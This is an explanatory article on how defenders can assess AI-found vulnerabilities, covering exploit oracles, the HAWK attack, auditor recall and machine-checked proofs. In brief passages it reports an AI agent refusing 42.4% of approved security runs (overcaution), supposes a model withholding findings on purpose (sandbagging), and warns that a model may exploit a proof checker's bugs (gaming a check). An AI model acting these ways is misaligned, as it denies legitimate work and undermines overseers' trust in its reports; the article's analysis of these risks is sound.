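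The probes seem fairly trustworthy when they trigger. The researchers replayed an "attack" that did nothing in all 25 combinations of app and setting, and no probe triggered. Maintainers had also confirmed 12 of the 23 new vulnerabilities that came out of the project. The evidence is weaker when no probe triggers, because the probes caught only 19 of 24 known flaws when the researchers replayed working exploits for them. Four of the five misses had effects that no probe was set up to detect, and the fifth needed a live victim to open something.

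Zhang and colleagues propose that maintainers run each submitted exploit against their own probes and deal first with those that break an important rule. The probes could also help with duplicates, since three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Two flaws may break the same rule, so a probe alone cannot identify the flaw. The researchers therefore replayed the exploits on versions with and without a particular fix to see whether the fix removed the effect.

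The probes took about 30 hours of work per app, with AI help on the code. They would replace only part of the review of each report, because someone still has to find the cause and judge the severity. Even if they replaced the whole review, which Aniszczyk and colleagues estimated takes one to eight hours, it would take four to 30 reports to save the 30 hours spent on them. The probes also need updating as the app changes. The experiment measured what agents could find, not maintainers' time, so the real saving is unknown.

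The work also needs someone who knows what the app is supposed to guarantee its users, which Mythos misjudged in curl's case. But that person can do most of the work before any reports arrive, and people who know less can run the probes afterward.

### Checking the test instead of each finding

Writing rules for every app is slow. Antiproof, the system that Shakevsky and colleagues built, instead tests what an attacker gains, which is much the same from one program to the next. Its oracle for unauthorized file access puts a long random secret in a file that outsiders should not be able to read. An AI agent attacks the running software over a network, and the oracle accepts the attack only if the agent returns the secret, which it has practically no chance of guessing, however persuasive its explanation. Other oracles test whether an attacker can run code, change files, get past a login, misuse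 the server to contact other machines or make the service unavailable.

The researchers scanned 50 widely used open-source projects, using automatic code searches to find candidate faults. The agents then tried to show that each fault occurs in an instrumented copy of the program, and that an attacker could gain something from it in a realistic installation.

| Project | Candidates | Fault shown | Attacker's gain shown |
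|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| QEMU (emulator) | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM (runs language models) | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Fewer than half of the demonstrated faults led to a demonstrated gain, and the share ranged from 49 of 56 in vLLM to none of 36 in QEMU. The QEMU faults may be harmless, or the agents may have failed to exploit them. The oracle cannot distinguish these cases, because a failed attempt does not rule out that a better one would succeed.

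The whole scan cost $2,828, or less than $6 for each accepted attack. At that price, it makes little sense for a person to study every candidate, and Antiproof does not require it. People review each oracle and test installation once, then reuse them for many findings. This saves a lot of work, but an error in a test installation can affect every finding that depends on it. For instance, if someone accidentally left passwords off, the software would appear to have a login flaw that real installations do not have. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore reviewed every test installation by hand.

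It is harder to check that the test setup is realistic than to check the secret. Most of the projects had no precise threat model, so AI agents inferred from the documentation how people install the software and whom it should keep out. If they inferred wrongly, the oracle could accept a working attack on a setup that the maintainers never promised to protect. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that maintainers sometimes dismiss flaws that criminals later exploit. Some programs need special hardware or an outside login service that is hard to imitate. The oracles also do not yet cover flaws that act inside a visitor's web browser.

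Of the 510 accepted attacks, the team selected 100 for manual review and disclosure, and 12 had received CVE identifiers when the paper appeared. The evidence for the other 410 comes from the oracles and the test installations. A defender without security training can understand what it means for an outsider to obtain the secret, but must trust someone else to judge whether the installation was realistic. That is still better than trusting a separate argument for each finding, because one competent reviewer can check the installation for many defenders.

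### An attack too large to run

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that recovers a key for signing messages in someone else's name. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

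Nobody can run the attack on the versions of HAWK meant for real use. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that attacking the smaller version, HAWK-512, would take 2<sup>108</sup> elementary steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps per second would need about ten million years.

| Version | Intended for | Work before the attack | Work with the attack | Evidence |
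|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> | complete run |
| HAWK-512 | real use | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> | proof and cost estimate |
| HAWK-1024 | real use | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> | proof and cost estimate |

(The HAWK-256 figures use a different measure of work from the others.)

HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers published for people to attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's code is expected to recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The code then signs a message with the recovered key and gives the signature to HAWK's reference software. If the software accepts the signature, the attack has worked, so someone who knows none of the mathematics can run this check.

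A success on the practice target does not show how the attack performs on larger versions. Straznickas and Weis therefore supplied a mathematical proof about a well-known problem, finding the shortest step between two points of a regular grid in many dimensions. They proved that anyone who can solve this problem in 257 dimensions can recover a HAWK-512 key by solving it a manageable number of times. The figures for the real versions combine this proof with a standard model of how much work such problems take.

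Only specialists could check the proof, but they had time and earlier work to start from. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's grid would make an attack possible, and Mythos found the symmetry. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step was missing. Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells cryptographic risk assessments, reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public forum within about five hours of the announcement.

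HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29 after confirming that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation needed to recover a key. NIST now lists it as withdrawn. Doubling HAWK's parameters would restore its security, but the team said this would make it uncompetitive. Its main attraction was efficiency, and co-designer Léo Ducas told Leiden University that a secure version would no longer be efficient enough. The withdrawal is strong evidence that the experts accepted the proof, but it is no evidence that they could check such a claim overnight or that anyone could forge a signature at the proposed sizes.

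An earlier attack on HAWK did worse when tested. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would have been far faster if four unproven assumptions about numbers held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), the cryptographer Saarinen recounts testing it on tiny versions of HAWK over two days with AI help. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts passed the stages under test, and at size 16 none of 51 did. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because 51 attempts at the size-8 success rate would all fail about 70% of the time. Stronger evidence came from a number that Saarinen connects with how many attempts the attack needs. It rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, whereas the claimed speed would allow roughly an eightfold rise. Cong Ling, one of the attack's inventors, later acknowledged that one of the assumptions was invalid. Saarinen needed cryptographic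 knowledge to design the experiment, but it exposed a problem that would have been hard to find by reading the argument.

Confirming a claim can also take longer than finding it. Alongside its attack on HAWK, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encryption with a shared key. The AES attack needs about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can carry it out. According to The Hacker News, the company ran a complete attack on a much smaller cipher, measured parts of the real one and calculated the rest. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Anthropic considers the HAWK attack much easier to verify because the code can run it from start to finish. Qtonic Quantum reports that participants in NIST's forum now want AI-found attacks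 to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on smaller targets.

### When the test shows nothing

A working proof of concept is good evidence of a fault, but a failed attempt to produce one may not be evidence either way. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the type and location of 40 critical flaws in web applications, together with the source code and a running copy. The agents produced a working exploit for 12 of them within five attempts. A defender who rejected every report without a working exploit would therefore have rejected 28 real, critical vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues say that people should still review a report when their system fails to confirm it. Better models would presumably confirm more, but they may also decline the task. In the Android experiment, the agent using Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, even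 though Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work.

Faulty proofs of concept can do more harm when they appear to show that a system is safe. In December 2025 developers learned of React2Shell, a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let strangers run their own code on affected servers. Supposed proofs of concept soon spread online, but many did not work against an ordinary vulnerable server. Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, warned that some worked only where developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. A defender who tried one of these on an ordinary vulnerable server would see nothing happen and might put off installing the fix.

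Defenders can check the test by first running it on an isolated copy they know is vulnerable. If nothing happens there, the test is broken or the set-up is wrong, and a quiet result on the real server is not evidence that the server is safe. For a published flaw such as React2Shell, it is usually safer to compare the installed version with the developers' list of affected versions. A new AI finding has no such list, and often no copy that anyone already knows to be vulnerable.

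## What a report of no vulnerabilities is worth

A crash can prove that a flaw exists, but a report of no vulnerabilities gives a defender who cannot read the code no test to run. A clean report from a good auditor looks the same as one from a poor auditor who missed every vulnerability.

In an extreme case from *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave GitHub's AI reviewer a test version of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, that contains many known vulnerabilities. The tool reviewed 878 of the 898 files and made no comments. It was a preview at the time, and AI auditors have improved enormously since. But a defender who saw only that result could have been reassured by the number of files reviewed, and would have had no sign that the tool had missed the vulnerabilities.

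The value of a clean report depends on the auditor's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw. If the auditor finds 90% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to about 9%. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance is still about 41%.

Recall matters just as much when the auditor does report flaws, because the defender then wants to know what it missed. An attacker may need only one remaining flaw. If a program has ten flaws and the auditor has a 90% chance of finding each, there is about a 65% chance that it misses at least one.

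### How flaws drop out of an audit

A model can read the faulty code and miss the problem, but it may also never receive the code. The software around the model, often called a harness, chooses which files to send, filters them and merges the results. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 open-source harnesses and maps 13 points where they can drop a real vulnerability before or after the model runs. For example, some harnesses have rules written for typical code and typical model replies, and treat anything unusual as "no vulnerability". The final report usually doesn't show when this has happened.

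A system can also find a flaw and fail to report it. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* traces 52 failures of the company's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, on a public collection of 1,507 known flaws. In eight cases the system did not find the intended flaw. In ten it found the flaw but rejected it as a false positive, and in 34 it could not produce a working proof of concept. A defender who received only proven findings would not have learned of the 44 flaws in the last two groups, though the system had found them. The test also supplied a short description of each flaw, which an ordinary audit doesn't have, so the system probably misses more flaws in practice.

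*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) measured the same kind of loss on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. The study tried 24 combinations of model and supporting software, and each model reviewed its own findings before reporting them. The models discarded 455 real problems, about 10% of those they had found, with each combination counted separately. A filter that raises precision can therefore lower recall, and the person who receives the report can measure only the precision.

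### Testing an auditor on known or planted flaws

The most direct way to estimate recall is to give the auditor an old version of a program with flaws that developers have since fixed, and count how many of those flaws it reports. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes such a test of MDASH on two heavily reviewed Windows components. The system found 96% of the 28 confirmed flaws in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all seven in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic.

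These are excellent results, but seven flaws is a small sample. A system that finds only 65% of flaws would still find all seven about one time in twenty. Microsoft's engineers had also written an add-on that builds log files to trigger faults in clfs.sys, and they partly credit it for the 96%. They had designed the system's AI agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so the system may find past flaws more easily than new ones. Microsoft warns that the figures do not predict how many of the next 38 bugs in the log component the system would find.

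Recall was much lower in a test on wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) rolled the library back to an earlier version and ran several AI scanners on it. They first scored the scanners on nine flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. Nine flaws are too few to distinguish a scanner that finds 40% of flaws from one that finds 55%, so they collected 64 vulnerabilities from later release notes.

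| Scanner | Model | Found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E (the researchers' own) | GPT-5 mini | 33 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
| All of these, plus BugStone-E2E with a second model | | 43 |

Neither Anthropic's scanner nor Visa's found any of the original nine vulnerabilities, so the smaller test would have made them look equally useless. Yet one found five times as many of the 64 as the other, even though both used the same model. A defender therefore cannot judge a scanner's recall from the model it uses. The scores are somewhat generous, because a scanner got credit for naming the right function even if it described a different fault in it.

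Maintainers without security training can run a small version of this test. They can give the auditor last year's release and compare its findings with the security fixes published since. But most projects will have only a handful of fixes to compare, and the model may remember them from its training data. To avoid the memory problem, *Revelio* (2026) includes a test with web search switched off that uses only vulnerabilities disclosed after every model in the study was released, which left only ten cases.

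A test on known flaws also leaves out every flaw that nobody has found. *HoF-Bench* (2026), from the security firm AISLE, consists of 95 vulnerabilities found by the firm's own AI system. Small, cheap models that were told which files to look at rediscovered up to 65 of them. Even a perfect score would not show whether they could find the kinds of flaw that AISLE's system misses.

Planting new flaws avoids the memory problem. Microsoft interviews security researchers using StorageDrive, a private sample driver with 21 deliberate vulnerabilities. MDASH found all 21, with no false positives. But people can plant only the flaws they think of, and code written for job interviews is presumably easier to read than most of Windows.

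The number of planted flaws can also affect the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each C file contained one, but only 39% when each contained nine. Models tended to stop after finding a few. These models are now old, but a test with one flaw per file could overstate a newer model's ability in the same way. Relying on any such test also means assuming that the model tries as hard on real code as on the test. A model might instead withhold findings on purpose, and a clean report would not reveal this.

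### Repeating the audit

A defender with no known flaws to test on can repeat the audit and see whether anything new turns up. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, an image library, ten times with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together the runs reported 243 different ones, but only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. The contents of a single report therefore depend partly on chance. On average, five runs found about 86% of the 243.

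The researchers estimated from how often each finding recurred that the scanner could report about 302 suspected flaws in all. Ten runs had found 80% of these, but the estimate covers only what this scanner can report, not every flaw in Pillow. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and 16 of them never reached the model. The scanner looks for patterns taken from past flaws, and it had no rule for the type of flaw in eight of the 16. The ten runs together reported four of the five that did reach the model, and a typical run reported one. Ten runs therefore had a recall of 19% on the 21 vulnerabilities, and more runs could have raised it to 24% at most.

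Studies disagree about how much results vary between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each audit five times. Of the known flaws that a model found at least once, it found about 85% in all five runs, but only 14% of its additional reports appeared in all five. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three runs, and some did about as well as a coin flip. The choice of flaws may explain part of the difference. Snyk sells a code scanner and used that scanner's findings as its list of known flaws. Models may find flaws more reliably when a conventional tool can also detect them.

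An auditor can be consistent and still have poor recall, because it may miss the same flaw every time. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this limit in its own result. Claude models repeatedly audited a set of written instructions for AI agents, which models of the same family had also written, until the ninth round found no problems. That round showed that the instructions were consistent as judged by those models, but not that they were correct. Ordinary software calls for similar caution, since successive AI scans of curl kept finding real problems after earlier scans had finished.

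### Comparing independent auditors

If two auditors work separately, the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. This way of estimating, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers use it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

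Software researchers have applied the method to inspections since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Suppose one auditor finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second auditor has found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it finds half of all flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of 60. As a formula,

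total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The auditors have found 50 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten should be left. A defender can do this calculation without understanding any of the flaws, although somebody first has to remove the false positives and decide which findings describe the same flaw.

The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the program actually has 100 flaws, including 40 of a kind that neither auditor can recognize. The auditors would still find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 60. Their lists would look the same whether ten flaws were left or 50. The problem is milder when some flaws are merely harder to find than others. Both auditors then tend to find the easy ones, which increases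 the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Capture-recapture also tends to underestimate defects when the inspectors are human. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. The estimates were usually too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience. Nobody yet has much experience of this kind with AI auditors, whose abilities change every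 few months.

AI auditors seem to share blind spots. Every scanner that Wu and colleagues ran on wolfSSL missed the same 21 of its 64 vulnerabilities. Four of these were in a type of file that none of the scanners could process. In AISLE's test, the flaws that all ten models missed were concentrated in infrastructure code written in C. The system presented in *Revelio* found 175 memory errors, including 122 that three other AI agents all missed. A defender who compared only those three agents' results would have had little reason to suspect that so many errors remained.

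Conventional tools may not catch the vulnerabilities that AI tools miss. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested both kinds of tool on 265 known vulnerabilities and found that both often lacked information about what a project's own functions do. If a tool has no information that a certain function releases memory, for instance, it may not flag code that uses that memory afterwards.

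The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor looks mainly for memory errors and the other for missing permission checks, they will share few findings however thorough they are, and the estimate will include many flaws that do not exist. A high estimate is still a useful warning that the audit is incomplete, but a low one is weak evidence that the work is nearly done.

Using several auditors is still worthwhile even if the estimate is unreliable. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their 24 combinations twice and confirmed 265 separate security flaws. The best combination found 60% of them over its two runs, and 14% of the flaws turned up with only one combination. None of the 48 scans reported a further 65 confirmed problems, including ordinary bugs, that are on the researchers' final list.

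### Assurances that models accept

Auditors are no longer independent if one of them sees the other's conclusions. Many AI systems lose this independence because they give a language model the output of a conventional code-analysis tool. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when that output is wrong. The researchers took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched, and asked models to audit each function with notes attributed to an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and the researchers made up others that a careful reader of the function could refute. The made-up notes were either false assurances that a missing check was present, citing a particular line, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

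False assurances made the models miss more real flaws. DeepSeek's chat model recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes about the relevant code were true, but 64% when they contained false assurances. The share fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy and sometimes improved it. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on patched functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

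The DeepSeek model could detect most false assurances, but it usually didn't dispute them during its audits. In those audits, it disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it, as a separate task, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model seems more likely to search the code when told that something is missing than when told that it is present. People have a similar weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

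Warning the models that the assurances still needed to be verified raised detection by 18 points in the first sample, but the improvement was much smaller and no longer significant on new functions. A separate checking step worked better. The model first tested each claim against the code, and a list of the claims that the code contradicted was then supplied for the audit. On new functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A model from Alibaba gained six points, which could be chance.

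The experiment used single functions taken out of their programs, and all the models came from four Chinese companies. Most ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the strongest current auditors may be less likely to accept a false report. One of the Alibaba models also went against the pattern, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms. Still, a defender who wants a second opinion on a clean report has good reason not to show that report to the second auditor.

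### Searching with a different method

An auditor that works differently is less likely to have the same blind spots. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, compared a code-reading model with symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values. At each branch, the tool records what must be true of the unknowns for the program to take that branch. It then uses an equation solver to look for values that would cause a crash or break a stated rule.

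For the address-book program, the unknown would be the number in the length field, and the rule would be that the program never writes past byte 64. The solver would find that any number above 64 breaks the rule, without trying each one.

Symbolic execution has rarely worked on large web applications, because somebody has to write the rules and a substitute for the database. Granberry and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write both, for 11 Python applications with 1.16 million lines of code. They then had the same model look for bugs by reading the same files. They counted a bug from either method only if a test reproduced it in the real application.

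| Method | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude reads the code directly | 1,824 |
| Symbolic execution pipeline, in all | 1,050 |
| – Claude noticed while writing the rules | 829 |
| – symbolic execution found | 221 |

Direct reading found far more bugs and cost less, but it missed 312 of the 1,050 that the pipeline found, including a third (73 of 221) of those found through symbolic execution. Most of those 221 were crashes on odd inputs that the application failed to reject. In the chat program Zulip, for example, a 108-character password caused a server error because a library accepted at most 100 characters. Another application checked whether some text was a number, accepted the superscript "²", and then crashed when converting it to a number. A reader can easily overlook such inputs because they look harmless, but the solver can find them whether or not they look suspicious.

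Most of these bugs are not vulnerabilities. Claude rated 689 of the 1,050 as low severity and one as critical. One of the researchers reviewed a sample without knowing which method had found each bug, and judged only about 70% of those from each method to be real. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the two methods find different things than it is that either finds many security flaws.

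The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of about 2,600 bugs in total, compared with the 2,136 the two methods found between them. It is hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low, because the methods favor different kinds of bug, which raises it, but both depend on the same model, which lowers it. The overlap is also approximate, because the researchers counted two findings as the same bug whenever they were in the same function.

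When symbolic execution finds nothing, the result can be worth more than an ordinary clean report, because the tool records how much it explored. If it follows every path through a function and no rule fails, it has covered all the inputs that the rules and the substitute database allow. But it did this for only 3.6% of the 5,406 functions it was given. For most of the others, it ran out of time, found a possible violation or could not run the function. Granberry and colleagues describe a search that stops early as evidence, not a proof. Even a complete search can miss a fault if the rule that Claude wrote demands too little.

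## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Testing cannot cover every input, and even the symbolic execution tool finished searching only a few functions. Formal verification can cover every input, using a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Nobody has to read the proof, because a computer can check it. The defender doesn't need to know how good the auditor is or how hard it tried, but does need a reliable checker and a specification that states the right requirements.

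### A proof about a list

Suppose a function adds up a list of n numbers. Programmers usually count positions from 0, so the last number is at position n − 1. The function works in three steps.

1. Set the total and a counter, i, to 0.
2. If i is less than n, add the number at position i to the total, raise i by 1 and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise, return the total.

The specification is that the function never reads a position below 0 or above n − 1. The function reads the list only in step 2, just after confirming that i is less than n, so the position is never too high. It is never too low either, because i starts at 0 and only rises. This proof covers lists of every length without anyone having to run the function.

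Tools such as Lean and Rocq can check proofs like this one. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written "less than or equal to n" in step 2, so the function reads one position too far. An AI model could still write a fluent proof that this version is safe. But somewhere the proof would have to conclude that i is less than n from i being at most n, and the kernel would reject that step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

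However, a function that ignores the list and always returns 0 would also meet this specification, since it never reads anything. The kernel would accept a proof that the function meets the specification even though the total would be wrong.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took more expert labor than most projects could provide. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

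On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly tests open-source software with random inputs. Each library has small test programs, called entry points here, that pass the inputs to part of its code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these entry points.

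For each one, the specification is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code for the program to check as it runs). If the address-book program from the earlier example had such a test, fuzzing might try millions of files and never produce an entry with a dangerous length. A proof would rule out the overrun for every file under 64 MB.

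When a program can crash, no valid proof of the specification exists, so failed proof attempts can help find bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's post lists 15 authors, so if all of them had worked on it full time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year. That is far less effort than seL4 took, for far more code. But the seL4 team proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures, so a library that returned wrong answers could still pass. Claude went further in at least one case and proved that the Linux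 kernel's implementation of zlib compression conforms to a published standard.

The project also converted the existing tests automatically, so no one had to write 239 specifications by hand. The people who wrote the tests had in effect already chosen what to check. A reviewer would mainly need to examine the conversion and the descriptions of the processor and of Linux that the proofs rely on. EconoTimes does not name anyone who reviewed these, but it reports that Anthropic invited independent verification. The company is publishing trusted components of the system, along with proofs for the programs that needed no changes, so outsiders can rerun the checker on at least those proofs. As with Antiproof's test installations, an error in a shared component could affect many results at once.

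Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote the proofs without help.

| Project | What the proofs establish | Lines of proof |
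|---|---|---|
| seL4 | the code does exactly what its specification requires | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | mostly that no input under 64 MB causes a crash or similar failure | about 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's messages stay secret and come from the right person, under stated assumptions | about 6.5 million |

The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take almost six years to read at one line per second without a break, but nobody needs to read them because the kernel checks them. The Signal proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and the kernel cannot check whether these are right. Reviewing them at 100 lines an hour would take about 260 hours and require an understanding of both cryptography and processors.

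### Whether the proof covers the installed program

Claude proved properties of compiled programs, the form that a processor runs, so a compiler error cannot undermine the proofs. But it used versions compiled for RISC-V processors. Most laptops and servers have x86 processors and need a different compiled version, which the proofs do not directly cover. If Claude had to patch a library first, the proof also does not apply to the unpatched release.

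Proofs for x86, which is notably harder to describe formally than RISC-V, are starting to appear. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux process on an x86 processor.

The Anthropic and Theorem proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a processor and a Linux system that behave as described. They therefore don't cover flaws like the Linux timing bug that Bajaj and colleagues found. A proof may not hold on a chip that behaves differently from its description.

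### Two bugs around a verified program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The programmer first removed the proofs and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program about 105 million times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs in the software as a whole.

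The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved anything. That part read a size from the file's header without checking it against the file's actual size, much the same mistake as in the address-book program. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of billions of gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses to manage memory. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, a calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The program could then write far past the end of the reserved memory. The proofs depend on the assumption that the runtime works, so they could not reveal the bug. A release on April 14 fixed it (Lean, 2026).

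Verification still helped a lot, because old compression libraries have a long history of memory errors and lean-zip withstood 105 million attempts to trigger one. But a defender who had read only that lean-zip was "proved correct" would not have expected a tiny file to crash it.

The theorem is also limited to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can send any file. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged. Lean-zip does compress data, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this.

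Announcements can hide such gaps. In October 2025 the company Succinct announced the verification of all the core chips in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer has run a program correctly. Gunton later wrote that the work had established strong security properties for parts of the system, but also described known limits and further gaps discovered since. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term.

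### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can contain bugs too. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong, but AI may be making them easier to find. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, which had a different bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

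The danger for defenders is that a model pushed to prove something false may keep trying until it finds a flaw in the checker. A second checker still helps, because the false proof would then have to exploit flaws in both, but both need to be up to date. Anyone who has kept an old proof can also recheck it with a corrected version of the checker.

Some Lean proofs rely on the compiler as well as the kernel, because Lean lets authors save time by running compiled code to settle a step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the firm's researchers could use this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied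 on compiled code. A defender who knows which assumptions are normal can run this command without understanding the proof.

### Can someone who cannot read the code read the specification?

People who can't program can easily understand the claim "The function never reads past the end of the list", but the kernel checks a formal version of it, which may not match. Mathematicians have the same problem. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 proof files that OpenAI had put through a checker, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

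AI models often write specifications that are too weak. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the task was to pair numbers so that no whole number above 1 divides both members of a pair. A model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so a program that paired 3 with 6, which are both divisible by 3, could still pass verification. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero, which every list passes.

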